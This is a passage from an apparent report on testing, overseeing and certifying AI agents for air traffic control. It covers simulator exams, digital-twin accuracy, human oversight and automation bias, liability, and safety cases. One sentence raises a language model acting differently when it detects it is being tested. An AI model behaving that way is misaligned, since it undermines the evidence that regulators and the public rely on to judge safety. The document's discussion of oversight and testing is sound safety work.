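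For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. These findings are more informative than the absence of actual losses of separation. The three half-hour runs total only 1.5 hours, so seeing no losses shows only that the rate is below about 2 per hour. Six failures to ensure separation in the same time is four per hour. If one in 10,000 of them led to an actual loss, Hawk would lose separation about once every 2,500 hours. Nobody knows the real proportion, but a tester could estimate it by replaying each case thousands of times with different winds and climb rates.

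Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), has this kind of check built in. It follows rules but simulates each plan before committing to it. The simulations include wind variations, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of communication in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Its developers have tried it on only a few exam-style scenarios so far.

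Mallard also makes it harder to keep the exam independent, because it plans with Project Bluebird's digital twin and the exam takes place in the same twin. If aircraft climb too fast in the twin, Mallard's plans will rely on that error and the exam won't expose it. Examiners should test such an agent in a simulator with a separately developed model of aircraft performance.

### Assuring the simulator

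Every result so far depends on the simulator. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) are building an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the digital twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. The case covers the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to the agents. The researchers do not yet claim to have completed it.

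The exam exercises need the least realism, because the twin only has to reproduce the training college's simulator. The researchers gave the twin the instructions trainees had issued at the college and compared the flight paths. Instructors suggested the acceptance thresholds, 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict.

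| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The average errors are small, and the researchers checked the aircraft outside the thresholds by hand, but the thresholds are fairly loose. If two aircraft are each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions, their combined error equals the entire 5-mile separation standard.

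Matching real aircraft is harder. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's predictions with a week of recorded flights and with predictions from BADA, the standard aircraft performance model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error was 566 feet per minute in descent rate and 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 1,009 feet per minute and 23 knots for BADA. Even so, an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, which exceeds the vertical separation standard.

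Even this comparison may overstate the twin's accuracy. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues report training the twin's predictor on data from July to September 2019. Unless they excluded the test flights from the training data, the error on new flights could be larger.

The twin can also generate a range of plausible flight paths instead of a single prediction. The share of simulated 737-800s that had finished their descent by a given time differed from the real share by at most 15.8 percentage points, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for this measure.

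That statistic is also a poor measure of accuracy at the extremes, which matter most in rare-event simulation. If a very slow descent happens once in 1,000 real flights but once in 10,000 simulated ones, the gap is only 0.0009. The predictor fits a bell-shaped statistical model to ordinary flights, and that model may be badly wrong for unusual ones. A tester who uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure needs separate evidence on extreme climbs and descents.

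The twin also can't yet simulate holding patterns or conditional clearances, such as a speed limit that starts 12 miles before a waypoint. The data requirements exclude emergency, military and police aircraft. Emergencies are part of the sector agent's operational domain, so an applicant would have to test its response to them some other way.

Regulators have not published detailed standards for digital twins in air traffic management. Pepper and colleagues consider it unclear whether an applicant should assure the twin and the agent separately or together. Assuring them separately lets applicants reuse evidence about the twin for several agents, but each applicant should at least check whether the manoeuvres its agent chooses most often depend on inaccuracies in the twin.

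### Tests of reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

Most tests of learned agents have been simpler than Hawk's exam. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to guide two aircraft through an artificial sector. Both flew at 30,000 feet, and the agent could only turn them. It learned with five actions: turning either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or doing nothing. Other software combined repeated turns into one instruction, such as "turn left 40 degrees".

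The baseline was a similar agent that learned with 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees. In 100 runs of up to half an hour, the five-action agent lost separation once and the baseline nine times. Luck in the test runs is unlikely to explain that difference, but luck in training could explain part of it, because the researchers compared only one trained agent of each kind.

One loss in about 50 hours, with only two aircraft to manage, is far too many for operational use. The better agent also issued an average of 81 instructions per run, or about 40 per aircraft, although its reward included a bonus for using fewer than 30. But its reward did penalise paths that would later bring the two aircraft too close together, even while the aircraft were still far apart. This is closer to ensuring separation than penalising only actual losses. Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier research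 for penalising only losses and for leaving out climbs and descents.

Success rates in this field can leave out safety violations. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) counts a run as a success if the aircraft reaches its destination, even if it broke the 10-kilometre separation standard on the way. The study reports losses of separation and near-collisions separately.

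*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) also tested whether language models can keep aircraft apart, by having them control small drones in a simulator called BlueSky. The base model had many near-collisions and very few successful flights. Training on examples reduced near-collisions, both between drones flown by language models and with drones that followed fixed rules. The researchers ran ten episodes per setting. Even if none of the ten had a near-collision, the true rate could still be about one in four episodes.

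Ghazanfari and colleagues took the radio exchanges from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay and had nine language models answer the pilot in the controller's place. They used the real controller's replies as the baseline. Another language model graded a selection of the answers from 1 to 5. The nine models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who graded 180 answers gave scores about a point higher, but also scored correctness lowest.

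The low score is partly due to the test, which gave the models the conversation but no radar, so they often lacked the information to give a correct instruction. Newer models might do better, but they would also lack information about aircraft not mentioned in the conversation. The grading favoured the models in one respect, because it used only the answers most similar to the real controller's. All the test data came from one flight.

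The most useful result for testers is that errors build up. With the most detailed set of instructions, the models started answering just "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction, and each such reply in the conversation made the next one more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, performance largely recovered. A test that grades each message separately, given a correct conversation history, would have missed most of this problem. Applicants should therefore test a language model on whole conversations that include its own mistakes.

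A European project called HAVEN plans a more ambitious trial. According to sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), the project will develop a "digital ATCO" (air traffic control officer) that handles routine tasks by itself and leaves critical decisions to human controllers. HAVEN has not yet reported test results.

### Whether a human exam suits a machine

The best argument for a human exam is that experts notice problems that simple measurements miss. If the researchers had counted only losses of separation, Hawk would have had a perfect safety record. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests alone can't capture the situational judgements of trained controllers. They also think current agents are close to human performance in routine scenarios. That seems generous, since the best exam result so far is a near-pass at the first stage of controller training.

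The exam is good evidence about people partly because trainees also take written and oral exams, and those who pass train further before they work alone. NATS can also use earlier trainees' performance in the job to check whether the exam picked out safe controllers. No agent has a comparable record, so a satisfactory grade for Hawk predicts less than the same grade for a trainee.

Machines also fail differently from people. A trainee who handles three crossing conflicts well will probably handle a fourth that differs slightly, but a neural network may not. A confused trainee may hesitate or ask for help, whereas a language model may give a fluent wrong answer, which a listener is less likely to question. One controller's weakness affects one sector at a time, but if all 32 basic sectors of the London centre used the same version of an agent, a flaw could affect them all at once.

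A human exam can also be too strict. Falcon lost marks on controlling partly because its highly optimised paths did not resemble the techniques that trainees learn. Familiar technique matters if a controller supervises the agent, because the controller has to recognise a mistake quickly. If the agent works alone, an unusual path may be acceptable as long as the agent maintains separation. An applicant could ask the regulator to drop the criterion for familiar technique for an unsupervised agent, but not the safety criteria.

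If a language model can tell it is being tested, it may behave differently than in operation, which weakens the evidence from any test.

An applicant can treat the human exam as a minimum and add tests that no trainee could take. An agent could repeat the exam exercises 10,000 times with small changes to the wind, the timing and the wording of messages. These runs would total 5,000 simulated hours and take one machine about four days at 50 times real speed. If the aircraft never lost separation, the upper bound on the rate of such losses would be about one per 1,700 hours. Instructors couldn't watch every run, so software would have to check whether each clearance ensured separation. Keane and colleagues describe a measure of this kind. Before relying on it, the applicant should compare its results with instructors' grades on the same runs, especially where the aircraft stayed apart but an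 instructor judged the clearance unsafe.

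## Specifying who is responsible, the human or the AI

In the supervised version of the sector agent, the agent sends routine clearances and a controller can stop them. If a clearance leads to a collision, people will ask whether the controller or the AI was responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four things here:

- *Authority to act* is permission, under the law and approved procedures, to take a particular action.
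- *The task of monitoring* is a duty to watch someone or something else act and to notice mistakes.
- *The ability to intervene* is practical. It takes information, time, skill and a control that works.
- *Legal liability* is an obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty afterwards.

Different parties can hold different parts of the responsibility. The sector agent has the authority to send a clearance, the controller has the task of monitoring it, and the manufacturer may be liable for any damage. If clearances arrive faster than the controller can check them, nobody has the ability to intervene. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong warns in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

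An AI system can have authority, monitor and intervene, but it can't be liable, because it has no money or licence to lose and the law doesn't treat it as a person. An applicant who writes "the AI is responsible" still has to name the people or companies that will answer for it.

### Who holds authority now

The pilot in command has the final say over a flight. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* traces this authority to the international rules of the air, the EU's operating rules and US regulations, which also let the pilot depart from the rules in an emergency. A pilot can refuse an unsafe clearance, whether a controller or an AI agent sent it.

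A controller needs a licence that covers the sectors they work. An agent can't hold one, so its authority to send clearances must come from the air traffic service provider's approved procedures. The provider answers to the regulator for those procedures and for staffing and training, as an airline does for its own flights. The design approval holder, the company that obtained approval for a piece of equipment, must show that the design meets the rules and investigate failures in service.

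Using an agent does not remove any of these duties, but it can make them harder to carry out. For example, a controller who no longer chooses every clearance has to work out what the agent is doing and why.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It applies to aviation only through the rules that the European Commission has yet to adopt. The text, which appears online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

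- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The last two are difficult for the sector agent because a controller can't take back a clearance that a crew is already following, and the aircraft keep flying even if the agent stops.

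The system's provider must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Article 14 doesn't set how quickly an overseer must be able to act, or make the overseer liable if oversight fails. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and risk management among those requirements, so a manufacturer can't use human oversight to make up for an inaccurate agent.

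An organisation can measure whether oversight works. In a checklist, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often people override the system. The detection rate is more useful, because a low override count can also mean that nobody is checking. The simulator test with inserted mistakes would measure the detection rate.

### Cooperation and collaboration

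EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation (2A), the system helps a person reach their own goal, under a fixed division of tasks. It reports what it has decided or done but doesn't need a shared understanding of the situation. EASA's example of an automatic taxiing system, described in Inside Unmanned Systems, fits this pattern because the crew monitors the system and can disconnect it at any time.

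In *collaboration* (2B), the person and the system work towards a common goal and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot called Proxima, which, according to AIN (2024), monitors the pilot's state and workload. EASA expects such a system to propose alternatives, respond when the person rejects them, and alert the person to a poor decision when time is short, so the person and the system monitor each other.

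If tasks can pass between a controller and an AI agent during the work, the controller may think the agent is watching two converging aircraft when the agent has assigned them to the controller. Both need to see who currently holds each task. A transfer should take effect only when the receiving side accepts it, as when one pilot hands the controls to another.

### Remote and delegated oversight

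For Level 3, mefby reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 describes two ways to meet Article 14. With *remote oversight*, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a human.

Delegated oversight fits poorly with Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning humans. EASA might argue that people still oversee the operation by designing, approving and auditing the monitoring system. The Commission also has some discretion over how it writes Article 14 into aviation rules. But an applicant shouldn't assume that a second machine will count as human oversight until those rules exist.

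The table shows what each arrangement needs. The Level 2 rows are based on EASA's objectives. EASA's guidance for Level 3 is still a draft, so the last two rows are inferences from the tasks involved.

| Arrangement | Information | Alerts | Training | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation (2A) | What the system has done and will do next | When it leaves its domain or can't do its task | Its limits and the fixed division of tasks | Veto before an action |
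| Collaboration (2B) | Also its picture of the situation and who holds each task | Also when it disagrees or a task changes hands | Also how to challenge its proposals | Stop any action and take back any task |
| Remote oversight | A summary that someone who hasn't been watching can grasp quickly | Early enough for a complete takeover | Regular practice at sudden takeovers | Control of the whole operation, with a spare communication link |
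| Delegated oversight | Records and health reports for the organisation | To the oversight system, then to staff on call | For engineers and duty managers | Automatic switch to a backup; managers can suspend the service |

Remote oversight depends most on the alert. An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't send an alert, so independent software has to. Delegated oversight has the same weakness if the oversight system uses the same radar data as the agent.

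### What an explanation has to tell the controller

*Operational explainability* means giving the person who uses a system the right information about its output at the right time. For EASA, an explanation must let that person judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data.

A controller with only seconds to decide can't read a long explanation. Suppose the sector agent clears an aircraft to 35,000 feet when the crew has asked for 37,000. The controller needs to know that another aircraft will cross at 36,000 feet in two and a half minutes, and that the radar data is current. A display could draw the crossing path and mark the point of conflict. It could show the agent's reasons for preferring a climb to a turn when the controller asks for them.

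EASA wants an AI system to inform people before it takes an action that affects how the operation proceeds. In EASA's example, a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should tell the crew first, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft performs. In a very urgent situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, and the system can explain afterwards. Training partly makes up for the missing explanation, because people who know how a system usually works can interpret its actions without a message.

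An explanation must also be valid. If the neural network chooses a clearance and the sector agent's language model writes the reason for it, the reason may be fluent but wrong. A safer design shows the controller what the conflict checker calculated. This doesn't explain why the network chose the clearance, but the controller mainly needs to know whether the clearance is safe.

### Evidence on people who monitor automation

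In one of the best-known experiments on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut down the engine, although the other engine instruments showed normal readings.

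These results show that an applicant can't count the person as an independent safeguard. The fault tree for the sector agent assumed that the controller misses one conflict in ten. If controllers missed 41%, as the students did when the aid missed an event, the calculated risk would be about four times higher. An aid can still improve on people working alone. If people respond to every event the aid points out and to 59% of those it misses, an aid that points out 95% of events leads to a correct response 98% of the time, slightly better than the 97% without one. If the aid pointed out fewer than about 93% of events, people would do better without it.

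Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) found a similar pattern with experienced controllers. A conflict-detection aid improved their performance when it was reliable, but when it was wrong, they were worse at spotting a particular conflict than they were without it.

The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. This is a concern for controllers, whose work consists mostly of such tasks. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, surveyed aviation professionals for EASA. Airport Industry-News reports that respondents were worried about "de-skilling", though a survey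 of opinion can't show that skills have declined.

Surprise also makes takeovers slower and less predictable. In another 747 simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as an aerodynamic stall. The pilots responded consistently when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses to unexpected emergencies were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

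A recent study for EASA, led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots on duty. African Pilot reports that the research did not find reduced crews as safe as two pilots, and that new cockpit technology would need years of testing with two pilots first. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* gives a similar account from pilots' associations, which campaign against reduced crews. Neither article gives takeover times, and findings about pilots may not apply to controllers.

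An applicant therefore has to measure takeover times for the actual agent. The average is the wrong figure because half of controllers may be slower. If 59 independent takeovers are a fair sample of those in service, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future takeovers will be no slower than the slowest one measured. The test should include surprise failures late in a quiet shift, since controllers who expect a failure will react faster.

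### A responsibility table for the sector agent

The table below covers five actions in the supervised version. "Provider" means the air traffic service provider, and "maker" means the agent's manufacturer. The times are illustrative, and an applicant would replace them with measured ones.

| Action | Proposes | Decides | Executes | Monitors | Can override | Answers afterwards | Time available / needed |
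| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a routine clearance | Agent | Agent | Agent, then crew | Controller | Controller, crew | Provider, maker | 10 s / 40 s |
| Correct a clearance that has caused a conflict | Controller | Controller | Controller by voice, then crew | Nobody | Crew | Controller, provider | 94 s / 110 s |
| Agree an unusual handover | Controller | Both sectors' controllers | Controller | Neighbouring controller | Either controller | Both controllers, provider | 5 min / 1 min |
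| Take over as traffic nears the agent's limit | Domain monitor | Domain monitor | Controller | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Provider | 4 min / 3 min |
| Take over after a sudden failure | Failure alarm | Controller | Controller | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Provider, maker | 90 s / 3 min |

The first row requires the controller to check each clearance against the traffic, which nobody can do in the time available. The check takes 40 seconds, but the agent displays each clearance for only 10 seconds before sending it. A longer display wouldn't help, because at 120 clearances an hour, checking each hour's clearances would take 80 minutes.

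The provider could slow the agent down or reduce the traffic, but would lose much of the benefit. It could instead have verified software check every clearance and send only the unusual ones to the controller. If one in ten is unusual, the controller has 12 to check each hour, which takes eight minutes. The "monitors" column must then name the software for the other 108. The software needs evidence appropriate to that role, and the provider can no longer tell the regulator that a human supervises every clearance.

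In the second row, two aircraft are flying head-on, 30 miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute. They will be within 5 miles of each other in 94 seconds. The controller needs 40 seconds to recognise the problem and 10 to speak, the crew needs 10 to respond, and a slow climb of 1,000 feet takes 50. The total is 110 seconds, so the controller can correct the mistake in time only if the aircraft are at least 34 miles apart. The run-time monitor described earlier could intervene as late as 28.5 miles apart, which makes it the better safeguard here.

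The same row has "nobody" under "monitors", because the agent's software doesn't receive voice radio. A second controller could check the hurried correction.

In the last row, a controller working alone would be 90 seconds short of the time needed to take over, so conventional backup software has to keep the aircraft apart for at least that long. In the fourth row, the controller can take over in time, but with only a minute to spare. A remote supervisor covering several sectors would not have enough time if a storm pushed two of them towards their limits at once, because the two takeovers would need six minutes and only four would be available.

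The SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, a European plan for air traffic automation, says that responsibilities should match human capabilities and limitations. Comparing the times is a practical way to check this. It can also answer the question EASA suggested to the Asia-Pacific authorities, which is whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### Should a person make every decision?

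Pilots' associations want people to keep all decision-making authority. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, says an AI system should only present options, along with how it selected them and how confident it is. It says the pilot should choose an option, if any, start the action and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) likewise says pilots should be able to take full control from any system that affects the flight path.

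Their strongest argument is that a pilot who shares a decision with an AI system may choose whatever is easiest to defend later. For example, a pilot who thinks the system has picked the wrong diversion airport may fly there anyway, because an investigator would ask why the pilot rejected the advice.

When there is plenty of time, as there often is in a diversion, leaving the decision to the pilot has little downside. Requiring a human to decide is harder to defend when there are only seconds. Crews are already expected to follow collision-avoidance equipment even against a controller's instruction. ECA and IFALPA also say that accountable people must have a matching degree of control. By that principle, a controller who has no time to check a clearance shouldn't have to answer for it.

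EASA prefers graded delegation, in which the human role and the required evidence depend on how much authority the system has. Yi proposes a similar scheme for individual decisions. Some would be automatic, others would need human confirmation, and the system could make certain emergency decisions alone, subject to later review. Yi points out that approving every decision by hand could create safety risks.

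Graded delegation is weakest in the middle grades, where the machine acts at its own speed and a person remains accountable. The monitoring experiments suggest that people are bad at supervising machines in this way. Grading also doesn't settle who is held responsible afterwards. EASA tells authorities to ask who remains responsible under advanced automation but leaves the answer to them and the applicant. Graded delegation is still the most workable of these positions, provided the applicant assigns authority action by action and tests whether people can do what each grade requires of them.

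*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. An inquiry into a collision under the sector agent might find that the controller had a stop button and ten seconds to use it, and conclude that the controller failed to act.

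One reply to Elish is that operators sometimes make inexcusable mistakes, and a rule that never blamed them would weaken their reason to stay alert. Aviation investigators also look for causes throughout the system, and the 737 MAX inquiries criticised the manufacturer's assumptions and the regulator's guidance. Elish's argument is therefore better as a warning than as a prediction. But safety investigators don't control whether prosecutors, employers or newspapers blame the operator. The European Cockpit Association says that pilots are sometimes blamed for failures in the wider system, but gives no figures.

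Good records would protect a controller from unfair blame. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any time. For the sector agent, the recording should include when each clearance appeared, what else was on the screen and who held each task.

### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation from the makers of defective software. It applies to products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive still covers older products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

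The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that these are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but a claimant who can't explain a neural network's weights might still win.

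Several companies could be liable for the same collision, starting with the agent's manufacturer. The supplier of a defective language model could also be liable, as the maker of a component. A provider counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining an agent in a way that creates a new hazard is an example of such a modification.

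The directive also weakens the crumple zone. A contributing mistake by someone else, such as the controller, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victims, and the manufacturer can't limit that liability by contract. If the manufacturer controls the software updates, it also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale from a faulty update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

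Certification gives a manufacturer only limited protection from liability. The directive exempts a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but approval alone does not exempt a product. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For learned components, courts may have to decide whether this defence covers a failure that more testing would have found.

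The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so an airline can't use it to recover the cost of a destroyed airliner. It doesn't replace other claims, such as those that passengers' families can bring against the airline. It also doesn't affect whether a controller loses a licence or faces prosecution, even if the manufacturer has to compensate the families in full.

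## Arguing the safety case, gaining approval and keeping it

The applicant has hazard analyses, test reports, simulator results and measured takeover times, but none of these alone shows that the sector agent is safe enough to use. An assurance case connects them in one structured argument, which engineers usually call a safety case when safety is the only concern. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

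EU air traffic law already requires something close to a safety case. A service provider that changes its functional system must give a complete, documented and valid argument that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. Aircraft certification relies more on showing compliance rule by rule. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites NASA researchers who consider the assurance case the most suitable format for increasingly autonomous systems. The paper adds that EASA's machine-learning guidance at the time did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

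### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the backup can always keep the aircraft apart". *Evidence* is a test report, proof, analysis or record. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two.

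Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the result as a tree-like diagram. Claims appear as *goals*, a *strategy* explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, and a *solution* points to evidence. One kind of link connects a goal to its support, and another attaches its *context*, *assumptions* and *justifications*. An "undeveloped" mark shows that part of the argument is still missing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the main alternative, claims-arguments-evidence, which also works down from a top claim.

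A small part of the case for the supervised sector agent might look like this:

| GSN element | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Goal 1 | With the agent sending routine clearances, aircraft lose separation no more often than they do now |
| Context | The declared operational domain; named versions of the weights, prompt and tools |
| Strategy | Show that the design controls each unsafe action found in the hazard analysis |
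| Assumption | The hazard analysis found every unsafe action that matters |
| Goal 2 | The agent never sends a clearance that conflicts with a controller's spoken instruction |
| Goal 3 | The gate stops any clearance after which the backup could not keep aircraft apart |
| Goal 4 | Controllers and backup software can take over in the time available |
| Goal 5 (undeveloped) | The provider will notice if any of these claims stops being true |
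| Solution for Goal 2 | 6,000 simulated spoken instructions, with no conflicting clearance |

Goal 2 comes from the hazard analysis, in which the agent cleared one aircraft to a level that the controller had just assigned to another by voice. Suppose the engineers block the agent's clearances from the moment the controller presses the radio's transmit key until the controller confirms what has changed. The backup software separates any converging aircraft in the meantime. If the block never fails in 6,000 tests, the applicant can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.05% of the time.

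A reviewer then looks at 10,000 spoken instructions recorded in the real control room. Controllers gave 40 of them over a standby radio while technicians serviced the main one. The standby radio has its own transmit key, which isn't connected to the gate. The block would therefore have failed on 0.4% of instructions, at least eight times as often as the tests suggested.

Safety engineers call such a finding a *defeater*, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to characterise and manage defeaters. The 6,000 tests were sound, but they support Goal 2 only if they cover every way a controller can speak to a crew. If the applicant had stated that assumption in the argument, someone might have asked about the second radio much earlier.

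A proper repair connects the standby key to the gate and makes the gate block clearances whenever it can't determine which radio is in use. Rewording Goal 2 to cover only the main radio would be easier, but Goal 1 would no longer follow, because the hazard exists on both radios. After making the repair, the applicant repeats the tests on both radios, including a switch from one to the other mid-instruction. The engineers should also list every other channel that might carry instructions to a crew, such as the emergency frequency or the previous sector's controller. Each needs either a connection to the gate or a procedure that prevents a conflict.

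### AMLAS and SACE

Two methods from the University of York help applicants build these arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) deals with the learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and ends with a GSN template for the applicant to fill in. Developers who find a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

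The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in a defined environment. Developers must make those requirements measurable. For the climb network, "the path predictor shall not hide a conflict" might become "the predicted climb rate shall exceed the real one by more than 500 feet per minute in at most 1% of climbs".

AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. If 500 feet per minute is too generous a margin, the applicant could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe network. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell applicants to support this assumption in the safety case for the whole system.

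Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage method for systems that can make decisions without direct human control. The stages run from the operating context and hazardous scenarios through requirements and design to verification. One stage addresses operation outside the intended context. For the sector agent, this means arguing that the handover works when a storm pushes traffic beyond the agent's limits.

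AMLAS suits the climb network because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning done before deployment. They think it may also help with reinforcement learning, particularly its guidance on requirements and data. AMLAS is a poor fit for a rented language model because the applicant can't fill in the templates for data and training.

### From first talks to the finding

The applicant should show the regulator an outline of the safety argument long before the full argument is complete. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid late surprises. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) also advises early contact, as well as deployment in steps. These early talks are a good time to settle what test result would count as a failure, because the applicant has no results to defend yet.

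The two sides then agree which rules apply. For an aircraft function, such as the agent that picks a diversion airport, the rules may include a special condition, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. A special condition for the diversion agent might require it to stop recommending airports within two seconds of leaving its declared domain and to tell the crew.

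The applicant and the regulator also agree on a means of compliance, which here might combine 10,000 tests on inputs outside the domain with DO-178C evidence for the software that detects such inputs. In the United States, an issue paper typically sets out the problem, the FAA's position, the applicant's reply and the conclusion. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item. These documents can save an applicant from running two years of tests that the regulator later rejects, but they bind only the project they concern.

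The sector agent is ground equipment and would need two decisions in Europe. EASA certifies equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart. The air traffic service provider also has to notify its own authority of the change to its operation. If the authority chooses to review the change, the provider can't use the agent until the authority approves the change. A certificate for the equipment doesn't establish that a particular control centre has enough trained staff to use it.

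Regulators check only part of the applicant's work themselves. For aircraft, EASA decides how much to check based on how novel, complex and critical the design is and how well the applicant has performed before. A first learned agent would get close attention. EASA's engineers would read the plans and some of the evidence, watch important tests and challenge the argument. If they are satisfied, they make the finding of compliance. The finding covers only the versions, domain and conditions named in the application, so the approval of a language model that sorts messages in one sector does not extend to the same model elsewhere.

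### Safety cases that only confirm a conclusion

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger of fuel reaching a very hot air pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as documenting what they already believed and left many of the hazards unresolved.

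The same could easily happen to an agent. A company that has spent five years on the sector agent will want Goal 1 to be true, and its engineers can usually find some evidence for it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the common criticisms of safety cases, along with too little guidance on building a good argument and poor treatment of uncertainty. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence.

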